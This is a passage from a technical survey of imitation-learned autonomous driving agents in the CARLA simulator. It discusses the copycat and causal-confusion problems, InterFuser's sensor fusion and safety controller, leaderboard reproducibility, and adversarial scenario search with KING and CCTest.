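More driving data did not reliably improve CILRS, even though it should contain more rare events. Codevilla and colleagues trained the agent on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving and found that 10 hours gave the best results in most conditions. In the new town and weather, going from 10 to 100 hours cut success in dense traffic from 25 to 13 percent. When the town was empty, success fell from 91 to 55 percent, and the share of episodes that ran out of time rose from 4 to 42 percent. Codevilla and colleagues found that more data made the agent more likely to stop and never set off again.

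All the recordings came from one town, so extra hours mostly repeated situations that were already common. More data still helped in some cases. In regular traffic in the training town, 100 hours raised success from 83 to 87 percent. Networks without ImageNet training also did best with 100 hours, but still did worse than ImageNet-trained networks with less data. The contrast between towns was clearest at red lights, where the agent trained on 100 hours instead of 10 ran fewer of them in the training town (27 percent instead of 47) but more in the new town and weather (78 percent instead of 64).

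Codevilla and colleagues also tested how much results depend on chance. They trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. They report that success in dense traffic could change by up to 42 percent between runs. Starting from ImageNet weights reduced this spread only to 38 percent, compared with a drop from 23 to 4 percent in the empty town. In one pair of runs, the first agent tended to drive into the back of other cars, while the second kept stopping when there was no hazard, which suggests that the training data did little to determine when the agent braked. A benchmark result from a single trained network may therefore depend a good deal on chance.

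### A stopped car stays stopped

The cars that never set off again had learned a shortcut. If the expert waits 30 seconds at a red light and the simulator records ten frames per second, the car is stationary in about 300 frames, and staying put is correct in all but the last, when the light turns green. A network that receives the car's speed as input can get every frame but that one right with the rule "if the speed is zero, don't accelerate". A network that relies on the light but misclassifies it in one frame out of a hundred makes three errors, so training favours the rule. When the network is driving and the car stops, the rule itself keeps the speed at zero, so the car never moves again.

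Codevilla and colleagues called this the inertia problem. In *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) described a wider version and named it the copycat problem. The imitator infers the expert's previous action and predicts a similar one. It can do this without a speed reading, because two successive images also show whether the car was moving.

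A year later, Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, gave a rough condition for when this happens. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of frames in which the expert's action can't be predicted from its earlier actions, and count each such frame as an error of 1. A policy that only copies then has a training error of $\epsilon$. Let $E$ be the training error of the policy that would drive best. This is above zero because images are hard to interpret and no network fits the expert perfectly. Training prefers copying when

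$$E > \epsilon$$

In the traffic-light example, $\epsilon$ is about 0.0033 and $E$ is 0.01. Adding more recordings of the same kind barely changes either number. The condition is only a heuristic, as its inventors acknowledge, because a third policy might drive well and also have a lower error than copying.

They also found signs of copying in CARLA. They trained a small network to predict a driver's next action from its past actions alone. The network's average error was 0.016 for the expert and 0.0097 for an agent that had learned from sequences of images, so the agent's actions were more repetitive than the expert's.

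The copycat problem is a special case of causal confusion. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates causal confusion with two identical networks trained on recordings of a driver. The first network's images show the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The second network gets the same images with the dashboard covered. Both fit the recordings well. On the road, the first network brakes only when the light is on, which happens only when the car is already braking. The second drives well because it has to base its braking on what is in the road, such as a pedestrian.

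Extra information therefore made the driver worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduced this effect in simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the input. In Pong, the network with the extra input predicted unseen expert actions better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, where a network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out driving better than one without them but had nearly twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38 on average).

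### Why the shortcut delays an emergency stop

The same shortcut can keep a moving car from braking. Suppose the expert is driving at 35 km/h when a pedestrian steps out, and it brakes at 7 m/s². It stops in 1.4 seconds, or about 14 frames. In most of those frames the speed is already well below 35 km/h, which on a straight road strongly suggests that the car is braking. To predict the expert's action, the network needs to detect the pedestrian only in the first few frames. If it fails to detect the pedestrian then but predicts the rest of the stop from the falling speed, its average error can still be low.

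When the agent drives, no one has already braked for it. The car is still travelling at 35 km/h, a speed that nearly always went with driving on in the recordings, so the agent never gets the cue to brake. By the stopping-distance formula in the previous section, a car at this speed needs 11.6 metres to stop. If the pedestrian appears 15 metres ahead, the agent can delay only another 0.35 seconds before braking can no longer prevent a collision.

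*Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (Chuang, Yang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same failure. The expert brakes as soon as it sees someone crossing, while the copycat agent brakes late or not at all. In one of the 2021 CARLA tests by Wen and colleagues, an agent that received past images drove straight into a slow car ahead, but an agent trained with their remedy slowed down in time.

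As in the 2017 explanation, emergency stops are a small part of the data, but a network can also predict most of each stop without relying on its cause. The frames that teach it to react to a pedestrian are therefore an even smaller part of the data.

### Remedies

Codevilla and colleagues made the image network also estimate the car's speed. This pushed it to pick up visual cues for how fast the car should go, such as free space ahead or a red light, and to depend less on the measured speed. Some cars still failed to set off, but success in dense traffic rose from 28 to 42 percent in training conditions and from 13 to 24 percent in the new town and weather.

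Removing the speed reading is more drastic, and it deprives the agent of information it needs. The 2021 experiments in dense NoCrash traffic show how this hurts the agent, and they also test several remedies for agents that receive past images. All of these agents already had the speed-estimation task.

| Training method | Success with speed reading | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| Single image | 42.7% | 9.2% |
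| Past images, no further remedy | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Past images randomly removed | 34.0% | 25.3% |
| Previous action hidden by an adversary | 35.7% | 27.4% |
| DAgger with 120,000 expert answers | 35.2% | 28.3% |
| Keyframes given more weight | 43.4% | 36.8% |

Random removal trains the network to predict actions without history in some examples. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) traces the idea to Bansal and colleagues, who dropped the car's past positions from half of the examples. Wen and colleagues (2020) used an adversary, a second network that tries to recover the previous action from the first network's internal features. The first network learns features that make this recovery difficult but retain the information the previous action shares with the current one.

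Keyframe weighting directly targets $\epsilon$. A small network learns to predict the expert's actions from past actions alone. Where its predictions fail, something outside the car has probably made the expert change its behaviour, so the main training gives those frames more weight. This was the best of the remedies, and it requires no more expert driving. But when the agent had access to its speed, keyframe weighting only restored its performance to the level of an agent that never saw past images. If the weights are too large, the agent learns too little from ordinary frames and sometimes cannot follow its lane.

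Chuang and colleagues had part of the network predict the change in the expert's action instead of the action itself. When the expert repeats its previous action, the change is zero, so copying that action no longer helps. They report better driving in CARLA than with the earlier remedies. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then chose which subset to use by querying the expert or by testing the candidates by having them drive. Their method handled at most about 30 input variables, far fewer than a camera image contains.

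Reinforcement learning was the weakest approach in 2017, but *Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports almost perfect driving at every NoCrash traffic level, far above the imitation-learned agents of the time. Its best version used a compact description of the driving situation, so the result is weak evidence about learning to brake from camera images. It does show that driving in dense NoCrash traffic was possible, so the failures of the 2019 agents had other causes.

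### The copycat problem in 2026

Newer planners still depend heavily on their own speed readings. In 2026, Tang, Feng and colleagues, in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, gave VAD false speed readings on Bench2Drive. With the reading fixed at zero, its success rate fell from 16.91 to 3.45 percent, a relative loss of 80 percent. Their own design, which keeps speed out of one of two parallel branches, fell from 19.23 to 5.82 percent, a relative loss of 70 percent, so the change helped only a little. The test somewhat overstates how much the planners use speed as a shortcut, because even a planner that responds to the road scene needs an accurate speed reading to judge when to brake.

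Researchers also disagree about the diagnosis. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong et al., 2026) notes that some earlier work blamed covariate shift instead of causal confusion. The two explanations are compatible here, since a copied cue does harm only once the agent's own actions have changed what the cue means. Guo and colleagues, who work on robot arms, describe these failures as a persistent hazard. They say that each case has needed its own fix, apart from the resource-intensive option of querying the expert as in DAgger, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works for another.

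KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026), an open training recipe from November, names two key challenges in training driving agents. One is the copycat problem, which also appeared in CARLA: a policy that extrapolates its current speed brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. The other is that agents steer towards the route's target points even when those points lie off the road. KE:SAI trains on about 1,800 hours of public driving data.

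The recipe initially leaves out inputs that the network might rely on too heavily. In the first stage, the network learns to recognise the road and its users without knowing its own speed. The second stage adds a planner that receives the speed, and the third adds target points. KE:SAI also gives the network a camera image from one second earlier, which TransFuser had left out, so that the network does not have to infer the scene's motion from speed alone.

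## InterFuser (2022): more sensors and a safety controller

An agent that learns its speed by copying an expert can learn to brake for the wrong reasons. InterFuser, a CARLA agent from 2022, avoids much of this problem because imitation has little effect on its speed. Its network copies the expert's path and predicts where other road users are, and a hand-written controller uses those predictions to calculate how fast the car may go.

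Shao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer*, designed InterFuser with rare, dangerous events in mind. A footnote in their paper lists all four of the events described earlier. They wanted to fix two weaknesses of earlier agents. A single sensor misses too much of the scene, so InterFuser uses more sensors. It is also hard to find out why an end-to-end agent crashed, so InterFuser predicts a map of road users, which an engineer can check after a crash to see whether the pedestrian was on it.

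### Inputs and outputs

InterFuser has three cameras, one facing forward and two turned 60 degrees to the left and right. Their cropped images together cover about 96 degrees to each side, compared with 66 for TransFuser. The wider view helps it see cars that run red lights. If such a car approaches at 50 km/h on a collision course while InterFuser drives at its top speed of 6.5 m/s, the car stays about 65 degrees to the side, at the very edge of TransFuser's view but well inside InterFuser's.

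A fourth picture is the centre of the forward image at full resolution. It covers only about 22 degrees, but a distant traffic light is 2.3 times as many pixels wide as in the ordinary forward picture. The LiDAR map covers 28 metres ahead and 14 metres to each side.

Convolutional networks turn each of these inputs into a grid of features. A transformer then processes the features from all the sensors together, with labels that mark each feature's sensor and position. A second transformer makes the predictions using 411 queries, which are learned lists of numbers that each pick out the features relevant to one output. Ten queries produce waypoints, 400 produce the map of road users, and one produces the traffic-rule information: the state of the traffic light, whether a stop sign is ahead, and whether the car is at a junction.

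The map, which the paper calls an object density map, is a 20 by 20 grid of one-metre squares covering 20 metres ahead and 10 metres to each side. For each square, the network predicts the probability that an object is there, along with the object's exact position, size, heading and speed.

A rule-based expert with privileged information supplied 3 million training frames, or about 410 hours of driving, compared with 32 hours for TransFuser. The training routes included adversarial events. The network learns its waypoints from the expert's path and its map from the simulator's record of where everything was.

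Most squares on the map are empty, which creates a small version of the rare-event problem. If four of the 400 squares hold an object, a network that predicts an empty road everywhere has an average error of only 0.01. Shao and colleagues therefore average the error over empty squares and over occupied squares separately, and then take the mean of the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{prob} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathcal{L}_{empty} + \mathcal{L}_{occupied}\right)$$

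The blank map now has a loss of 0.5. This makes a lone pedestrian count for much more within a frame, but it doesn't make frames with pedestrians more common.

### How the controller picks a speed

The controller first decides which squares hold an object. A square counts if its probability is above 0.9, or if it is above 0.5 and higher than in the surrounding squares. The second rule catches objects whose exact position is uncertain without counting them twice. The controller ignores an object with a probability of 0.45.

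A tracker then follows each object from frame to frame and predicts its future motion from a moving average of its past motion. The controller treats pedestrians and cyclists as twice their real size. It calculates how far the car can drive along its predicted path without hitting anything in the next half second and in the next full second. It then subtracts 2 metres from each distance as a margin, giving $s_1$ and $s_2$.

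Let $v_0$ be the car's current speed, $v_1$ its speed after half a second and $v_2$ its speed after one second. The controller picks the highest $v_1$ that satisfies

$$(v_0 + v_1)\,T \le s_1$$
$$(v_0 + v_1)\,T + (v_1 + v_2)\,T \le s_2$$
$$|v_1 - v_0|\,T \le 1, \qquad |v_2 - v_1|\,T \le 1$$
$$0 \le v_1, v_2 \le 6.5$$

where $T$ is 0.5 seconds. The third line means that the speed can change by at most 2 m/s in each half second.

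Suppose the car drives at 6 m/s and a pedestrian stands in its path 10 metres ahead. Both distances are then 8 metres. The first condition alone would allow any speed up to 10 m/s, so the car could accelerate. The second condition becomes $6 + 2v_1 + v_2 \le 16$. The lowest $v_2$ the car can reach is $v_1 - 2$, so $3v_1 \le 12$. The controller therefore sets a target of 4 m/s and brakes now, because waiting would leave no safe option later. This target assumes that the car can slow to 2 m/s in the following half second.

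If the pedestrian is 12 metres away, the same calculation gives a target of 5.3 m/s. At 8 metres, no speed satisfies all the conditions, so the car needs another rule, such as full braking.

The equations overestimate how far the car travels, which leaves an extra margin. At a steady 6 m/s a car covers 3 metres in half a second, but $(v_0 + v_1)\,T$ gives 6. In the first example the car would travel about 4 metres while slowing to 2 m/s, but the equations give 8.

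The equations have a solution only if a stationary obstacle is at least $2v_0 - 2$ metres away. This minimum distance is 11 metres at 6.5 m/s and 20 metres at 11 m/s (about 40 km/h), which is as far as the map reaches. Above that speed, the controller could not find a solution for a stopped car ahead, even if the network detected the car as soon as it came within the map's range.

The map is also too narrow to give much warning of a car running a red light. At 50 km/h, that car crosses the last 10 metres in 0.7 seconds. InterFuser covers 4.7 metres in that time at its top speed, and it needs about 3 metres to stop when braking hard. Ignoring the length of the two cars, this leaves roughly a quarter of a second to detect the other car and start braking. The side camera may have had the other car in view for much longer, but the controller can use only what is on the map.

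When the car ahead brakes, the safety controller's weak point is its forecast of that car's position. If the car has slowed from 10 to 6 m/s over the last few frames, a moving average puts its speed at about 8 m/s, so the forecast places it too far ahead. Shao and colleagues found the simple forecast sufficient for their tests but named better detection and prediction as future work.

The rule for traffic lights is simpler, and the car makes an emergency stop if the predicted light is not green. The controller does not account for slippery roads, and its limit on how quickly the speed can change is fixed regardless of grip.

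### What each part contributed

Shao and colleagues removed InterFuser's parts one at a time and tested each reduced version on Town05 Long to find out which parts mattered. This benchmark has ten routes of 1 to 2 kilometres, each with ten junctions, in a town where the agent does not train. According to the team, road users emerge from hidden places very often there. The table gives infractions and blockages per kilometre.

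| Version | Driving score | Route completion | Pedestrians hit | Vehicles hit | Red lights run | Times blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front camera only | 40.3 | 99.9 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Front camera and LiDAR | 47.2 | 96.6 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three cameras | 43.0 | 98.0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Three cameras and distant view | 46.4 | 97.1 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
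| Three cameras and LiDAR | 49.2 | 89.6 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| All inputs | 51.6 | 88.9 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| All inputs, no controller | 43.9 | 96.3 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The extra sensors raised the driving score by 11 points. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.04 per kilometre to zero, and the distant view sharply reduced the number of red lights run. The small change in collisions with vehicles was well within the spread between runs.

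The figures for pedestrians rest on very few collisions. The ten routes total between 10 and 20 kilometres, so 0.04 collisions per kilometre is less than one pedestrian hit per run of the benchmark. The rates may also be wrong. For the model with all inputs, the listed infractions would give an average infraction score above 0.9, but the paper reports 0.586. The table omits stop-sign infractions, which could explain part of the gap. Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, warn that the CARLA Leaderboard is known to compute its detailed infraction figures incorrectly, and the Town05 runs may have had the same fault. Comparing rows is therefore safer than relying on any single rate.

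The car with all inputs also finished less of its routes, 88.9 percent instead of 99.9. A car that gets stuck early has fewer chances to commit infractions, but this explains only a small part of the better infraction score. If the car had driven the missing 11 percent and committed infractions at the same rate, its score would have dropped from 0.586 to about 0.55, still far above the 0.403 of the front camera alone.

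False detections are a likely reason the car gets stuck. If the map shows a nonexistent object in the car's path, the controller stops the car. The view then stays the same, so the false object may stay on the map. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / opendilab/interfuser issues and pull requests* includes user reports of a car that stops permanently for false positive objects, "ghost cars", and an agent held up by a pedestrian standing still. The older agents in the previous section also stopped and never set off again, but because they had learned to repeat a speed of zero. The ablation does not show whether false detections are the cause, since the version without a controller got blocked about as often, with a very large spread between runs.

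Without the controller, speed comes from the waypoints, as in ordinary imitation learning. Removing it lowered the driving score from 51.6 to 43.9. The clearest change was in red-light violations, which rose from 0.02 to 0.10 per kilometre. The controller's rule for lights is trivial, so much of its benefit may have little to do with the speed calculation. Pedestrian and vehicle collisions also rose, but vehicle collisions varied too much between runs to support a conclusion.

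How the network combined its sensors mattered even more than which sensors it had. When the team stacked the three camera images as layers of a single image, the score dropped to 21.5, about half the score with the front camera alone. Stacking lines up pixels that show different directions, which probably makes the scene harder to interpret. When the team kept the views separate but stopped the encoder from relating them to each other, the score was 46.8.

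Shao and colleagues also sorted InterFuser's failures by cause. In 45 percent, the network failed to detect an object. Another 15 percent came from inaccurate detections, such as a wrong speed or heading, and 15 percent from misread traffic lights. They gave no cause for the remaining quarter. A safety controller cannot brake for an object missing from its map, so better perception would have helped more than a better controller. The breakdown does not separate objects hidden until too late from objects in plain view. The paper also gives no results for the four events individually, so it does not show whether InterFuser handles a hidden pedestrian better than a red-light runner.

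### A top speed of 23 km/h

InterFuser's controller never sets a target speed above 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. (The paper's table of settings swaps the units of speed and acceleration.) Based on the stopping distances given earlier, a car this slow can stop with room to spare, even for the hidden pedestrian in Leaderboard 1.0. Most of the sudden events were therefore much easier than at normal city speeds.

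Shao and colleagues raised the driving score by making the controller more cautious. They widened its margin from 2 to 3 metres and lowered the top speed further, to 4.3 m/s. The infraction score also rose, but route completion fell. Because they changed both settings together, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the lower speed.

The room for error shrinks quickly as speed rises. Jaeger and colleagues doubled their expert's normal speed from 4 to 8 m/s (29 km/h), which is only 1.5 m/s above InterFuser's limit. When a pedestrian ran out, the faster expert could no longer avoid the collision if it waited for the pedestrian to start moving, even though it knew the pedestrian's exact position.

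### Two scores for the same ten routes

The InterFuser paper reports two driving scores for the full agent on Town05 Long, 51.6 in the ablations and 68.31 in the comparison with other agents. Route completion is also higher in the comparison, at 95 percent instead of 88.9. The driving scores differ by almost 17 points, far more than the reported spread between runs, which is 3.4 points for the lower score and 1.9 for the higher one.

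The higher score might come from runs without adversarial events. Researchers use Town05 both with and without them. For example, *LeTFuser* (2023) tests its agent once with traffic that follows the rules and once with pedestrians who suddenly cross and junctions where conflicting directions both get a green light. One caption in the InterFuser paper also specifies "Town05 Long with adversarial events", which suggests that the team may have used both versions.

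But Shao and colleagues describe all three benchmarks as including adversarial events and never mention leaving them out. *ReasonNet* (2023), by largely the same team, describes its Town05 tests the same way, and *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* treats events at fixed positions as part of the benchmark. The published descriptions do not explain the gap. The 51.6 is the better guide to how InterFuser copes with adversarial events, because the team discusses such events in those runs and reports the infractions.

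The same confusion appears in later work. *M2DA* (2024) presents an agent that adds a prediction of where a human driver would look. The agent scored 72.6 on Town05 Long, about 4 points above the 68.3 that the paper's main table lists for InterFuser. In the paper's ablations, the version without the two new modules has a score of 51.6 and a route completion of 88.9. Both numbers and their spreads are identical to those in InterFuser's ablation. A new training run would be very unlikely to match so closely, so the numbers are probably InterFuser's own. If so, M2DA's improvement over InterFuser's score of 51.6 is 21 points.

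### The leaderboard score and the attempt to repeat it

In June 2022 InterFuser ranked first on the public CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, with a driving score of 76.18. It completed 88 percent of the distance and had an infraction score of 0.84. TCP, which uses only a camera, scored 75.14. LAV, which trains on the paths of surrounding vehicles as well as its own, scored 61.85, and TransFuser scored 61.18. CARLA's server runs each submitted program on routes in two secret towns, so teams cannot train on those routes.

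Around April 2023, Jaeger and colleagues tried to reproduce these four results. They submitted each team's published code to the same server, either with the released model or with one they retrained.

| Agent | Reported score | Reproduced score | Model submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 76 | 34 | Released |
| TCP | 70 | 48 | Retrained |
| LAV | 62 | 25 | Released |
| TransFuser | 61 | 55 | Retrained |

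(They list TCP's reported score as 70, not the 75.14 in the InterFuser paper.) The three entries whose scores failed to reproduce were therefore InterFuser, TCP and LAV. Only TransFuser's score came close enough to the reported one for chance to explain the difference.

LAV's program ran out of memory after route 53, and the server gives zero points for a route on which the software crashes, so Jaeger and colleagues crossed the result out. If the run consisted of the usual 100 drives, LAV averaged at most about 47 on the drives before the crashes. That would be below 62, but it is weak evidence because the early routes may have been harder or easier than the rest.

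That explanation does not apply to InterFuser's result. The released model completed 75 percent of the route, compared with 88 percent in the original result, but most of the loss in driving score came from committing far more infractions, which lowered the infraction score from 0.84 to 0.45.

The original score is still a real measurement, because CARLA's server ran the program that the team submitted, but it is unclear how that program differed from the released one. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the server can repeat a submission but cannot check whether the published code matches it. The published code contained the main ideas of each paper, so they concluded that details the papers barely mention have a large effect on the score. One set of changes to TransFuser supports this conclusion, since it raised the leaderboard score by 19 points but lowered the Longest6 score by 2. Jaeger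 and colleagues also noted that their results could change if the teams updated their code.

Shao and colleagues do not appear to have replied publicly to the finding. The issues collected by Ecosyste.ms include one user question about the pretrained weights and another about the paper's scores on Town05 Long.

Jaeger and colleagues also ran the released InterFuser on Longest6, whose routes are public. Its driving score was 47, the same as TransFuser's. It hit fewer vehicles (1.14 per kilometre against 2.45) but twice as many pedestrians (0.06 against 0.03), the opposite of what the Town05 ablations suggested. It also ran out of time far more often (0.52 times per kilometre against 0.06). InterFuser has a higher top speed than TransFuser, so it probably lost the time by stopping or crawling unnecessarily.

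Another agent in the same test, TransFuser++, scored 69 and hit no pedestrians using a single camera, LiDAR and about a quarter of InterFuser's training data, so extra cameras were evidently not essential. InterFuser's transformer decoder, one of its less advertised features, did prove valuable. When Jaeger and colleagues added a similar decoder to their version of TransFuser, its Longest6 score rose from 40 to 57. The old design averaged the features over the whole scene before planning, which discarded much of the information about where things were.

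Despite these results, *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) chose InterFuser and TransFuser as test subjects partly because of their top performance on the leaderboard. Its 120 test routes include 16 on which other road users cross in front of the ego vehicle and force it to brake. Both agents are reasonable subjects for such a study, but the released InterFuser model is the one that scored 34.

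## KING and CCTest: scenarios found by search instead of written by hand

Every agent tested on a CARLA benchmark meets the same scripted events, whatever its weaknesses. Suppose an agent always stops for a car that brakes directly ahead but fails to react to one that has stopped across two lanes. A script for the first event will never expose this fault. Writing more scripts helps only if somebody thinks of the right situation, which may differ from agent to agent.

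*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) automates the search for such situations. It starts with ordinary traffic and repeatedly alters the paths of other cars until the ego vehicle crashes. The agent under test drives in every attempt and can react, so the search adapts to how that agent drives.

KING tests two imitation-learned agents. One is an early version of TransFuser with a single front camera. The other, AIM-BEV, uses no sensors. The simulator gives it an exact top-down map of the road, the lanes and the surrounding vehicles, so its crashes can't come from failing to detect a car within the map's range.

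Both agents first drove 82 short routes through junctions in CARLA's Town10, in dense traffic and with a hand-written scenario that sends several vehicles into the junction at once. Each agent collided in 43 of its 246 runs (17.48 percent). The expert program collided on 3 of the 82 routes. The two agents' identical figures are a coincidence, but they suggest that knowing where every car is doesn't by itself prevent collisions.

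### From ordinary traffic to a collision

Each search covers 20 seconds of driving in 80 steps. Hanselmann and colleagues put one, two or four other cars on routes that pass close to the ego vehicle's. An expert program drives these cars at first, so the starting point looks like normal CARLA traffic. Each car has two commands per step, one for steering and one for acceleration. With four cars, the search can adjust 4 × 80 × 2 = 640 numbers. It tries to minimise the cost

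$$C = \phi_{ego} + \lambda\,\phi_{adv} + \gamma\,\phi_{road}$$

where $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are fixed weights. The first term draws one car towards the ego vehicle:

$$\phi_{ego} = \min_i \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} d(s_t^0, s_t^i)$$

Here $d$ is the gap between the ego vehicle and car $i$ at step $t$, and $T$ is the number of steps. If one car averages 14 metres away and another averages 9, the term equals 9, and only the second car's path affects it. This discourages solutions in which several cars converge on the ego vehicle.

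The second term keeps the other cars from hitting one another:

$$\phi_{adv} = -\min(d_{min}, \tau)$$

where $d_{min}$ is the smallest gap between any two of them during the run. Widening that gap lowers the cost until it reaches the safety margin $\tau$, after which there is nothing more to gain. The third term is a penalty for cars that get close to the edge of the road. A search fails outright if one of the other cars leaves the road or hits another.

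The search objective doesn't require these cars to obey traffic rules or drive as people do. Hanselmann and colleagues accept this because they were looking for rare situations, and note that not all of their scenarios are likely to occur often in daily traffic.

In each round, the program simulates the 20 seconds with the agent driving and calculates the cost. It then works out how changing each command would affect the cost and adjusts all the commands slightly to lower it. The search stops at the first collision with the ego vehicle, or after 180 seconds of computing.

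This requires derivatives, which CARLA's physics engine doesn't provide. KING instead uses a kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as a two-wheeled vehicle and calculates its next position, heading and speed from the current ones and the two commands. For example, raising a car's acceleration by 1 m/s² for one quarter-second step makes it 0.25 m/s faster. If its other commands stay the same, ten seconds later it is 2.5 metres further along than it would have been. If the ego vehicle is passing just ahead at that moment, the gradient shows that this early change would help close the gap.

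The other cars' commands also affect the cost indirectly. When a car comes closer, the agent may brake, which changes the gap again. Calculating that effect requires derivatives of the agent's input and of its whole network, but CARLA doesn't provide derivatives for its camera images. KING therefore leaves the effect out of the gradient, although the agent still reacts in every new run. AIM-BEV's map allows the full calculation, so Hanselmann and colleagues used it to compare the two gradients. With the full gradient, a round took 3.27 seconds instead of 1.90, which left time for about 55 rounds instead of 95, and the search found fewer collisions. They suspect that the indirect effect will matter more once agents get better at avoiding such attacks.

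### What the search found

The table gives the percentage of 80 starting situations in which each search made AIM-BEV crash. The last three methods use no gradients and instead try changes and track their effect on the cost.

| Search method | One other car | Two | Four | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KING | 86.3 | 82.5 | 78.8 | 82.5 |
| KING with the full gradient | 78.8 | 72.5 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
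| CMA-ES (an evolutionary algorithm) | 67.5 | 75.0 | 62.5 | 68.3 |
| Random search | 62.5 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 66.7 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 63.8 | 68.8 | 63.8 | 65.0 |

KING beat the best of these alternatives by 14 percentage points (the 20 percent in the paper's abstract is the relative difference). But random search succeeded in two thirds of the situations, so making AIM-BEV crash usually didn't require a more sophisticated method.

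TransFuser also crashed in about 80 percent of situations with four other cars. These rates can't be compared directly with the 17 percent on Town10. They are the share of situations in which the search could produce a collision given many attempts, while the Town10 figure is the share of ordinary runs that ended in a collision.

Hanselmann and colleagues sorted the crashes into six groups. Cut-ins, rear-end collisions and head-on collisions were the most frequent, and the rest happened during merges, with oncoming traffic or at junctions. In one example, another car stops inside a junction and TransFuser doesn't slow down in time. In another, AIM-BEV fails to brake for a vehicle that has stopped between two lanes. The search moves only cars, so it doesn't test how the agents respond to hidden pedestrians.

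Some of the crashes may have been impossible to avoid. To filter these out, Hanselmann and colleagues put their rule-based expert in the ego vehicle's place and had the other cars repeat their final paths. If the expert got through safely, they counted the scenario as solvable. The expert failed in around 20 percent of the scenarios, which leaves roughly 60 percent in which the agent crashed and the expert did not.

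### Training on the crashes

The expert's drives through the solvable scenarios can also serve as training data. Hanselmann and colleagues collected about 300 such scenarios for AIM-BEV, held back a fifth for testing, and trained the agent further on the rest with the usual waypoint loss. For comparison, they trained another copy of the agent further in the same way, but only on ordinary traffic. The first column of results below covers the held-back scenarios, and the others cover the hand-written ones in Town10.

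| Extra training data | Collisions, found scenarios | Collisions, Town10 | Route completion, Town10 | Driving score, Town10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 17.5% | 93.9 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary traffic | 57.1% | 19.5% | 95.7 | 86.9 |
| Found scenarios | 28.6% | 6.1% | 91.9 | 88.4 |
| Both | 28.6% | 8.1% | 94.4 | 90.2 |

The drop in collision rate from 100 to 28.6 percent overstates the benefit of training on the found scenarios. The original agent collides in all of them because the search selected scenarios in which it does. The other cars repeat fixed paths, so an agent that merely drives a little faster or slower may never meet them. Extra training on ordinary traffic taught the agent nothing about emergencies but still lowered the rate to 57.1 percent, so the drop from 57.1 to 28.6 percent is a fairer estimate of the gain.

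The Town10 results are better evidence, because the test scenarios there didn't come from the search and the found scenarios came from other towns. Training on ordinary traffic brought no improvement in Town10, while training on the mixed data cut collisions by more than half, to 8.1 percent, without reducing route completion. Training on the found scenarios alone cut collisions further, but the agent also completed less of its routes, so part of its safety may have come from excessive caution.

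Collisions fell after the researchers changed the training data, which supports the 2017 explanation that imitation-learned agents crash partly because dangerous events are rare in the data they learn from. But the researchers retrained only AIM-BEV, which has the exact position of every nearby car. A camera-based agent would also have to recognise the danger in its images, and they didn't test whether the same data would teach it to do so.

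### CCTest: calculating the hardest fair test

CCTest, short for critical configuration testing, constructs situations in which safe driving is possible and tests whether agents crash anyway, rather than searching for a crash and then checking whether it was avoidable. In CCTest, a test case is potentially safe if every vehicle in it has a safe course of action. A critical test case is the hardest of these, with the smallest distances at which the ego vehicle can still safely go first.

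A 2025 study applied CCTest to four end-to-end agents: InterFuser, TransFuser, MILE and LMDrive. MILE is a camera-based agent whose network outputs driving commands directly, and LMDrive plans its path with the help of a large language model. A typical test has an ego vehicle that must give way, a second vehicle arriving on the priority road, and a stationary vehicle beyond the point where their routes meet. The same agent drives both moving vehicles, so a collision can't be blamed on a different, reckless driver.

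Let $x_e$ be the ego vehicle's distance from the junction, $v_e$ its speed, and $B(v)$ the distance in which the agent can stop from speed $v$. Waiting is safe if

$$B(v_e) \le x_e$$

Going first is safe if the ego vehicle clears the junction before the other vehicle reaches it and can then stop behind the stationary one:

$$v_a\,t \le x_a, \qquad B(v') \le x_f$$

where $x_a$ and $v_a$ are the arriving vehicle's distance and speed, $t$ is the time that the ego vehicle needs to clear the junction, $v'$ is its speed on leaving, and $x_f$ is the distance from there to the stationary vehicle. The team used each agent's measured stopping distances and acceleration.

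If InterFuser starts at 4 m/s, 1.9 metres before a junction that is 20 metres across, it has to travel 21.9 metres to get clear. This takes about 4.4 seconds at its measured top speed of 5 m/s. A second car at 5 m/s covers the same distance in that time, so the agent must wait if that car is closer than 21.9 metres and may go if it is further away.

When routes merge, the second car needs room to brake, but it doesn't have to stay away until the ego vehicle has left the road. The condition becomes $B(v_a) + v_a\,t \le x_a$, which gives a critical distance of only 4.2 metres for InterFuser at the same starting speed.

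The testers varied the distances around these critical values and ran each case five times. The percentages below are shares of all runs in a situation, counting collisions, blocked junctions and dangerous rule violations as unsafe. They depend on the distances tested, so they don't estimate how often the agents would fail in traffic.

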